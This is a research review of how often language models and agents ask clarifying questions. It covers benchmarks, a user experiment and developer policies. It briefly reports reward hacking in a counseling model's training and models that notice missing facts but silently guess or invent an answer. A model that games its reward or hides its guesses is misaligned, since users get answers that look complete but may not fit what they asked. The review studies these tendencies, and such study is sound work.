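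Ratings of single replies can even encourage questions. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counseling model with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences for the next reply. The training encouraged replies that stacked several questions together or ended by offering the patient two options. The same habits appeared when the model was trained on up to four replies in a row, with the same reward model scoring each one. However, counseling questions rarely serve to clarify a request, and psychologists may value them more than most raters would.

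## How often chat assistants ask, and whether they notice ambiguity

Most of the training experiments used small models that researchers had trained themselves, but the assistants people use also ask few clarifying questions. In a November 2026 test, the leading chat models asked for clarification on at most 11% of vague requests when given no instructions about asking. Many models can detect some ambiguity when told to look for it, but they also wrongly flag clear questions as ambiguous.

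### Clarification in chatbot logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real chatbot use rather than the simulated dialogues of the earlier work. One set of logs, WildChat, contains conversations with OpenAI's models from people who shared their data in return for free access. The other, Bing Chat, contains conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, which also ran on OpenAI's models. For comparison, the researchers used MultiWOZ, which contains conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, where one asks for help with tasks such as finding a hotel and the other plays the assistant.

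GPT-4o-mini labeled each message, for example as a clarification, a follow-up or a correction. Three researchers also labeled 108 messages by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, but after discussion and relabeling they reached an average kappa of 0.71. Measured against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 0.75. Its F1 for clarifications was 0.67, but the sample contained only seven clarifications.

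| | Chatbot logs | MultiWOZ (human assistants) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant messages that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User messages that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant messages that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User messages that correct or reword something | about 23% | about 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that chatbots were three times less likely than their own users to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. The human assistants in the MultiWOZ dataset clarified in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the chatbots, so the logs don't show that a chatbot clarifies less often than a person in the same role.

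The difference in follow-ups is harder to interpret because a user's follow-up is often another request, such as "Can you make it longer?" after the chatbot has written a story. Assistants have little reason to make such requests, so we should expect users to make more of them. But the imbalance was much smaller in MultiWOZ, which suggests chatbots ask for less information than human assistants do.

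The tasks may explain much of this. A human assistant booking a hotel needs the dates and price range before starting, while a chatbot can write a story from a one-line request. Questions about dates and prices are in effect clarifying questions, because the right response depends on the answers. GPT-4o-mini may have labeled many of them as follow-ups because the request was easy to understand. If so, the 2% rate for human assistants is too low. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the different tasks make direct comparison difficult. They also had no access to Bing Chat's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which may have affected how often it asked.

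Chatbots often gave more than the user had requested instead of asking a clarifying question. Users corrected or reworded something about three times as often with chatbots as with human assistants. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with another attempt at a request from the previous half hour. The chatbot had probably misunderstood some of these users, but others may just have found the reply wrong or badly written.

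Users who corrected or reworded a request early were also more likely to do so again. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns were corrections or rewordings, but after such a turn, the rate for the next turn was 30%. In Bing Chat, the rate rose from 8% to 32%. A difficult task or a demanding user could produce both failures, so this doesn't show that the first caused the second. The figures also compare second turns with first turns, and corrections may be more common later in a conversation. A better comparison would be with second turns that followed a first turn without a correction or rewording.

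### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat logs to build Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. They first trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, whether the user would later correct the chatbot, clarify something, follow up or do none of these. This is difficult without seeing the chatbot's reply, and the model scored 0.61 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They then selected requests for which the model's prediction was both correct and confident.

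To pass, a chatbot had to ask a clarifying question where the user had gone on to correct or clarify something, and a follow-up question where the user had followed up. On the remaining requests, it had to ask neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, passed 23% of the time on average. A model that never asked anything would have passed 24% of the time. The seven models passed 96% of the requests that needed no question and about 2% of the others.

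Some of the requests labeled as needing a clarifying question didn't obviously need one. For example, a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" Another user wanted a prediction for a soccer match, but the models lacked up-to-date information about the teams, and asking the user wouldn't have provided it. The labels are based on how users reacted to older OpenAI models, so they don't establish that a question would have helped.

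The researchers also tried adding an instruction to ask a question whenever their predictor predicted trouble. This brought Llama 3.1 8B to 54%, compared with 27% for the best model without the instruction. So even a small model will readily ask questions if something else determines when it should. However, the predictor had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of data as the predictors that selected the test requests. The test also stopped after the chatbot's first reply, so it couldn't show whether the questions led to better answers.

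### Judging ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that doesn't ask may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Su and Cardie tried to separate these possibilities by having ten models answer 1,000 AmbigQA questions and, in a separate test, judge whether each one was ambiguous. Annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and the rest as clear.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
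|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
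| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions. Most of them also called about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of their apparent recognition comes from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. The average difference was 12 points, and Qwen2.5 14B barely distinguished the two kinds of question.

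The bias remained after annotators rewrote the ambiguous questions as 2,460 more specific ones, each meant to have a single reading. GPT-4.1 still called 52% of these ambiguous, and GPT-4o 65%. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts," which is true of many ordinary questions. The annotators also made mistakes, so the models may have been right about some of the supposedly clear questions.

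Even when models correctly labeled a question ambiguous, their explanations often differed from people's. The models' explanations more often were that several people or things shared a name, while people's more often were that the question left its scope open. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

When they had to answer, most models did so more than 95% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking for clarification on roughly 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one.

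GPT-5-nano classified these replies, and its labels are sometimes inconsistent. For ambiguous questions, it marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as asking a question and none as refusing. Those labels imply that about 99% contained only an answer, but it marked just 91.7% that way. Even if all the replies in that gap had included a question, asking would still have been rare. There is also some doubt about which Claude models Su and Cardie tested, because an appendix table lists versions 4.5 instead of 3.5. The other models are no longer current.

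When Su and Cardie repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages included, the models asked clarifying questions even less often. For ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without using them to check whether it is ambiguous.

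Their figures also support a more favorable reading, that many models judged ambiguity better with the passages even though they asked about it less. Nine of the ten models got better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, and the average difference rose from 12 to 21 points.

### Whether models know but do not show

The table shows that the better models detect some ambiguity but ask about far fewer ambiguous questions than they can identify. This is a weaker claim than Su and Cardie's description of the models as "knowing but not showing" that a question is ambiguous. The researchers had also told the models to answer directly, so a model that answered may only have been following instructions.

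Another possible reason a model doesn't ask is that it can answer only one reading of the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a test that instructs a model to ask only if it can reliably give different answers to at least two readings. If a model knew the salaries of soccer players but not those of American football players, asking which sport the user meant wouldn't help it answer users who meant American football. In Su and Cardie's tests, GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 55% of the questions that had been rewritten to be specific, so it probably knew the answer to just one reading of some ambiguous questions. Even then, it could have told the user which reading it had chosen.

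Reasoning models provide more direct evidence because researchers can sometimes read their chains of thought. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, created 1,311 incomplete math problems by removing either a necessary fact or the question itself. In their example, a user gives the length of a living room and the size of a tile, then asks how many tiles to buy without giving the room's width. The researchers tested five models that newer ones have since replaced: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Plus, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

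The table shows how often the models asked, averaged across the five models and two sources of problems:

| | Problem alone | With an instruction to ask if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 26% | 50% |
| Missing question | 16% | 49% |
| Complete problem | 2% | 4% |

These models asked much more often than the ones in Su and Cardie's tests, and they rarely asked about complete problems. The instruction led them to ask many more useful questions and few additional unnecessary ones. Incomplete math problems are an unusually easy case, though, because a missing number can make them impossible to answer, while a chatbot can give some kind of reply to most vague requests.

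Huang and colleagues could read the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus. When a fact was missing and these models failed to ask for it, the need to ask appeared in their reasoning in roughly 20% to 30% of cases. One model wrote that it might give the wrong answer if it didn't ask, drafted a question and then answered anyway. This is better evidence that models can notice missing information without asking about it than separate tests of noticing and asking, because both the recognition and the failure to ask occur in the same reply.

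It was still a minority of the failures. In about three-quarters of them, the models tried to work around the missing fact in their reasoning, for example by assuming a value for it. They had noticed that something was wrong but treated it as part of the problem to solve. When the question itself was missing, they mentioned asking in no more than about 6% of failures and nearly always invented a question to answer.

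Training on written reasoning may make models even less likely to ask for missing information. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model on complete and incomplete problems. One learned from the final replies alone, and the other also learned from the reasoning behind them. When a problem lacked a fact, the first copy asked about 78% of the time and the second 57%. The second copy was better at solving complete problems, so the researchers see a trade-off between asking and solving.

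### Models that must choose between asking and answering

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to begin each reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is." All 1,020 opening requests were meant to be ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification on about 75% of them, GPT-4.1 on about 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 89%. The lowest rate was 53%, for Llama 3.1 8B. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. The two tests used different requests, but the contrast suggests that instructions have a very large effect on whether a model asks.

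The models also asked about some kinds of ambiguity more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about nearly 98% of requests with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report," but only 27% of those with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing." The benchmark counts direct answers to requests with an unclear scope as mistakes, although many users would be happy with a general introduction.

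Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little and get worse as the conversation continues. Much of the decline seems to come from their scoring. They seem to count a conversation as correct only if the model made the right choice at every turn so far, and such a score tends to fall even if the model's accuracy stays the same. For every model, the published score by the second turn is close to its first-turn score multiplied by its separate accuracy on the second turn. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 72% on the first turn and 64% on the second, and its published score is their product, 46%.

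On the second turn, some models asked too much. When a simulated user had already supplied the missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly went on to answer only 37% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%. Other simulated users declined to clarify, with replies such as "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped asking in only 14.5% of those conversations. So a model that asks too little by default can ask too much when its instructions present asking as one of two options.

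### Whether newer chat models ask more

The newest rates come from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the November 2026 paper that also tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. Zhang and colleagues took 250 detailed requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One obscured what the user wanted done but kept the details, and the other also removed most of them. In one example, a user wanted a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto for a business meal, with a private room and at about $120 per person. The vaguest version was "Palo Alto Japanese food."

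The models' only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. They asked about the following shares of the vague requests:

| Model | Task unclear | Task unclear and most details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

In these rates, a reply that gave an answer and then asked a question, such as a list of restaurants followed by a question about the user's budget, counts as an answer. Two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of the vague requests called for a question first. But they had seen the complete requests, so they knew what was missing. Someone who hadn't seen them might think it sensible to send a few restaurant suggestions.

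Guessing led to worse answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer on how well it covered what the user originally wanted, with 1 as a perfect score. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on the complete requests and 0.38 on the vaguest ones.

After being told that it could ask a question when necessary, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions about 38% of the requests with an unclear task and 47% of the vaguest ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the model already had the ability but that it was being suppressed. But the model also asked about 43% of the complete requests, up from 1.6%, so the instruction made it ask more often without making it much better at deciding when to. A similar instruction had added few unnecessary questions on math problems, possibly because a complete math problem needs nothing more from the user, while almost any open-ended request could use another detail.

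Newer chat models may ask slightly more often than older ones, but it is hard to tell because no published test seems to compare successive versions under the same conditions. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions and GPT-4.1 on 0.3%, but both had been told to answer directly. The leading models in Zhang and colleagues' test asked somewhat more than Llama 3.1 8B, which is older but also much smaller. There is no sign of a large increase. In tests that included GPT-5.4, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, often went ahead without asking even when they noticed missing information.

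Newer models may also notice that something is missing without realizing how much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models puzzles they could solve only by requesting missing facts. When a logic puzzle lacked two facts, the models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated. They often stopped asking too early, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly. They could solve the logic puzzles when they had all the facts, so the main problem was knowing what to ask for and recognizing when they had enough.

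People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The builders hardly ever asked about a word that could refer to more than one thing, but they often asked when they were unsure about the task. They typically built something first and then checked whether it was right. Language models instead asked more about ambiguous words and less about the task. Prompting them to reason first made their questions more frequent and more relevant.

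In most of these cases, the person giving the instructions seemed to have left the wording ambiguous on purpose to save effort, and Madge and colleagues think a question would often have helped little. A model that doesn't ask about ambiguous wording may therefore be doing what a person would do, at least when the listener can act on a guess and then check it.

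## Whether users and developers want more questions

In a recent experiment, people were more satisfied with a chat assistant that first asked them two good questions, and they checked its replies less carefully. The result is evidence against the idea that assistants rarely ask because people would rather have an answer. However, developers' written policies often favor a guess with a stated assumption, so some of the guessing is deliberate.

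### An experiment with and without questions

For *Is That Clear?*, published in November 2026, 180 people each used an assistant to make three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half got a reply immediately, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

Each decision had three parts, and each part paired a stated requirement with a preference the user hadn't stated. In one case, the user had to buy a smart lock and get it installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, and either choice could meet the deadline.

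The researchers prepared the replies in advance so they could plant mistakes. Each person saw three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The faulty replies still followed any preferences the person had given. For instance, someone who wanted to install the lock might get a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the reply with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then either used the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

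| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Were satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |

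All of these differences except the last are statistically significant, and they are small to moderate in size. Review time differed by 0.54 standard deviations. The overall share of replies accepted unchanged rose from 46% to 60%, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The published figures imply differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for the three ratings. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

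The questions made people more willing to accept any reply, correct or faulty. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones. The gap stayed about the same, so people didn't get worse at telling good replies from bad ones. Accepting a correct reply is a benefit because it avoids a pointless revision.

Some of this willingness was probably justified, because replies suited people better when the assistant asked questions. For any preference the assistant hadn't asked about, the researchers picked one of two options at random, so a reply would match about 1.5 of a person's three preferences without questions and 2.5 with them. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of replies to 11%.

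Better-fitting replies can't justify overlooking a broken requirement, though, and how often people overlooked one depended on where the mistake was. When it was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, people accepted the faulty paragraph 72% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time. When it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, the figures were 59% and 37%, almost the same as in the group without questions (57% and 38%). The questions seem to have made people less careful mainly about the topics they covered.

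The researchers suggest that answering a question makes a topic feel settled, or that people skim a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who was asked a question also got a reply tailored to their answer.

This may not matter in practice if asking improves the replies enough. The experiment was designed to give both groups the same number of faulty replies. At these acceptance rates, asking would have to reduce the share of faulty replies by a quarter to keep users from accepting more of them than before. A question about preferences might not do that, since the answer adds no information about the requirements the user has already stated.

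The conditions were also unusual, because two-thirds of the replies contained a mistake and the participants did not have to live with the lock or the apartment. The results may not apply to other kinds of mistake. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error.

### Satisfaction, ratings and outcomes

These results fit the single-turn explanation. In HH-RLHF, raters who compared single replies slightly preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. Participants in this experiment gave ratings after the assistant had used their answers, and they were more satisfied when it had asked questions.

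But the comparison is rough, because the study's questions were probably better than many of those in HH-RLHF. The researchers kept the 18 of 54 candidate questions that were most likely to affect the recommendation, and each question offered two options with their advantages and drawbacks. A proper test would have the same people rate a question when it appears and again at the end of the conversation.

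Satisfaction after a conversation is a poor measure of whether the question helped. Both groups got the same number of replies that broke a requirement, yet the group that answered questions was happier and felt less need to check the replies. If developers rewarded a model for satisfied users, it could learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers improve the reply. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by comparing the final answer with what the user had expected to produce their labels.

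The experiment may also have been unfair to direct answers. People who got an immediate reply asked for changes 54% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group, but the session moved on without showing them a corrected version. They therefore judged the draft without seeing the revision, much as a single-turn rater judges a clarifying question without seeing the answer it would have made possible. A fairer comparison would let both conversations continue until the user was satisfied and count the total time.

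### How many questions people will answer

In *Is That Clear?*, only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and the two questions received average usefulness ratings of 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. But participants were paid and answered only two multiple-choice questions, so the study is a weak test of users' patience. The review times also exclude the time people spent answering, because timing began when the reply arrived. Earlier research reviewed in the paper is less favorable. One study found that clarifying questions increased trust and confidence but could demand more mental effort. Another found that good questions helped people search but poor ones hindered them.

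*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 76 people who each completed six rounds of an image-description task. In each round, the participant saw a picture and described it so that an image generator could recreate it. An assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop answering at any point. The generator then made a single image.

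The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in half of the rounds and a version that the researchers had trained with simulated users in the other half. In training, the researchers hid details of a picture from the model and rewarded it for the share of those details that it recovered by asking questions.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
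| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the target picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the image came to the target than one made from the participant's first description. Identical images would score 1 on this measure, so both gains are small, but the trained model's gain is nearly twice as large. Its users answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more.

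People have limited patience even for useful questions. Participants answered a median of three per round, and no more than one in at least a quarter of the rounds. They could earn a $2 bonus for good results, so people without such an incentive might stop sooner. The trained model had a clear advantage when participants answered three to five questions, but no significant advantage when they answered one or none. Better questions may therefore be of little help to a user who will answer only one.

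M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier with the trained model because they felt they had already said enough. But its questions were about 21 words longer, so people may have tired of them sooner. The study didn't measure satisfaction or how demanding people found the task. It also can't show whether people would have preferred an immediate image, because both versions of the model kept asking until the participant stopped.

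The training improved the model's questions more than its decisions about when to stop. In tests with simulated users, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details when it had to ask one question for each, while the original recovered 28%. When the trained model could choose when to stop, it tended to stop too early and recovered less. A second version, trained with simulated users who might give up at any point, did no better with impatient users than the first.

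Users may sometimes reveal more about what they want by reacting to a draft than by answering a question. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, present a tool that helps people turn loose criteria such as "originality" into measures for comparing texts. They point out that people may not be able to explain what they mean until they see their description applied, and may then change their minds. Asking such a user to define originality first could be less useful than showing a ranking and letting the user object to it. This supports combining drafts with questions, and the tool does ask questions when a description has many possible meanings.

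### What developers ask for

OpenAI has changed the wording on clarifying questions in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors in the first version, from 2024. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that by February 2025 the corresponding heading put stating assumptions first: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

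In the more detailed October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that if a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can," while stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions." For example, someone who pastes in code and failed tests without comment probably wants a fix.

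An assistant could follow this policy on the football question without asking anything. A robust answer would cover both sports, and a safe guess would name one and say that it is an assumption. A guess that never mentions the sport would not follow the policy.

OpenAI wanted more caution when the assistant takes actions. If the user's goals are unclear, the assistant should try to avoid irreversible consequences. If the user may have made a mistake, it should lean toward asking before doing anything that could cause serious harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants the assistant to book an entire business trip to London. The recommended reply lists assumptions, including nonstop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections before booking. This spares the user a series of questions but still gives them a chance to object.

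OpenAI also warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Even useful questions can weaken the user's own checks, as in *Is That Clear?*, where people relaxed after answering them.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the spec organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A model that remembers that a user follows the NFL would have less reason to ask which kind of football they mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

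Anthropic's policy also allows both asking and guessing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." But it also lists behaviors that make Claude "more annoying and less useful," including asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a job instead of just replying.

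In one of their examples, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have wanted formal language and not thought about French speakers, or it may have wanted English whatever the user's language. If nothing else in the instructions settles the matter, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude might hedge by replying formally in both languages. Claude can't easily ask which was meant, because the business that wrote the instructions usually isn't in the conversation.

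Neither policy rules out clarifying questions, and some products ask them by design. *Is That Clear?* gives two examples: OpenAI's deep research and Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A misunderstanding at the start of a long report wastes more work than one in a chat reply. These products suggest that developers can get a model to ask when they think it is worthwhile. However, the questions may come from an instruction or a fixed opening step, so they don't show that the underlying model has learned when to ask.

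### Side effect or product decision

In 2022, OpenAI listed guessing among ChatGPT's limitations, but by 2025 it was recommending a safe guess for many unclear requests. The published wording doesn't explain the change. OpenAI may have concluded that users prefer a guess, or it may have adapted its policy to what its models already did well.

Models can end up asking few clarifying questions even without a product policy that discourages them. The Mistral model that Shaikh and colleagues trained rarely asked for clarification, though it had no commercial policy to follow. However, it may have picked up this tendency from a commercial model through its machine-written training conversations.

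The low rates in current assistants are harder to interpret, because some of what looks like a failure to ask may be what the developer wanted. The November 2026 test of vague requests didn't count a reply as asking if it gave an answer first and then asked a question, but OpenAI's October 2025 policy would allow such a reply.

Counting silent guesses, in which a model neither states its assumption nor covers the other likely meanings, separately from guesses with a stated assumption would better measure how much of the behavior is unintended. OpenAI's 2025 policy calls for stated assumptions, and Anthropic's calls for a question when a request is genuinely ambiguous, so a model that silently picks one of two likely meanings follows neither policy.

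Companies' published policies don't show why models rarely ask clarifying questions, because they don't reveal which responses the training data reward. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was training its models to follow its Model Spec but that they did "not yet fully reflect" it. The company repeats this in the 2026 version, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but that the company may also train with some narrower guidelines it doesn't publish widely. A company could want its model to ask about real ambiguities while its raters or reward models still scored complete-looking answers higher.

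For simple, low-stakes requests, answering before asking questions seems to be largely a product decision, and often a reasonable one. When a request has several likely meanings and the model guesses at one without saying so, that is more likely to be a side effect of training, though it may come as much from example replies with few questions as from the ratings.

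## How often coding and computer-use agents ask

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task. In recent tests where agents received incomplete instructions and could ask about them, some never asked and others asked every time. Some models now ask even when they could have worked out the answer themselves, so it is no longer true that all models rarely ask.

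### Why the choice is different for an agent

Tools affect how likely an agent is to guess wrong, how hard the mistake is to fix and how much trouble a question causes. An agent can avoid some wrong guesses by looking around. If a user mentions "the budget file," the agent can list the folder and may find only one. But the agent may also take dozens of steps before the user sees a result, so after a wrong guess it can waste hours of work or send an email that can't be taken back. Questions are also more disruptive, because the user may be busy elsewhere and the work stops until they return.

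Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses value, they gave agents incomplete tasks, stopped them from asking questions, and supplied the missing information partway through. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

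When the goal of a short tool-use task was unclear, agents solved 40% of tasks without the missing information and 80% with complete instructions. They solved 78% when they received the information after 10% of the usual number of steps, but only 50% when they received it after 30%. After 70% of the steps, the information made no difference.

When the agents didn't know which data or file to use, they solved 33% of tasks without the information and 57% with complete instructions. They solved 46% when the information came after 10% of the steps, and 36% when it came after 30% or 50%. Gulati and colleagues say this kind of information keeps its value until about halfway through, but their figures show a quicker decline.

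On code repairs with a missing rule or requirement, agents solved 68% of tasks when they learned of it after 90% of the steps, compared with 56% when they never did, so the reported finding that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none is too sweeping. Some of these results come from very few tasks, but the advantage of an early answer is large when the goal is unclear. An agent that explores first and asks later may therefore ask a better question but get less use from the answer.

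### Agents that could ask a simulated user

Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from a larger test. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with complete tasks from three sources: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real code repairs. A language model picked out pieces of information in each task and deleted one or two. The researchers then ran agents on the edited tasks to see whether the deletions mattered.

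This check is useful because deleting information doesn't always make a task incomplete. Cutting the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users, so the team filtered out such cases. Of the 285 incomplete tasks they kept, agents always failed on 121, sometimes succeeded on 94, and reliably worked out the missing information on the other 70, which Pu and colleagues call benign.

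The agents had a tool for asking the user questions. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing information. To anything else, it told the agent to use its best judgment. The table shows how often the agents asked at least one question:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
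| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked the most on every kind of task, and it asked on many benign ones. It asked in 81% of its attempts at the 100 code repairs, 35 of which were benign. Even if it asked in every attempt at the other 65, it must also have asked in nearly half of its attempts at the benign ones. By the same reasoning, it asked in at least 85% of its attempts at the benign tool-use tasks.

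GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the incomplete code repairs when it could ask questions and 69% when it couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% either way. Sonnet could often find what it needed in the code, so its low rate of asking on code looks less like a failure to notice gaps than the table alone suggests. It still solved fewer repairs than GPT-5.2 did with questions.

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the attempts that included a question. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of them, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It flagged Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little in 31%, Gemini 3 Pro in 27% and the other three models in 21% to 25%. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent asked nothing, so they miss the clearest cases of asking too little.

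The rates in the table can change a lot from one study to another. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on office tasks from the same source, again with a tool for asking and a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had found 87%, 79% and 32% for these models. The order is the same, but the rates are far lower, perhaps because Gulati and colleagues used fewer tasks or set up the agents differently. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the session, which is late to clarify a goal.

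### Newer agents on the web

The models in those tests date from late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models that operate a web browser. It included 38 information tasks, such as finding and comparing products on live websites, and 36 action tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email on copies of real sites.

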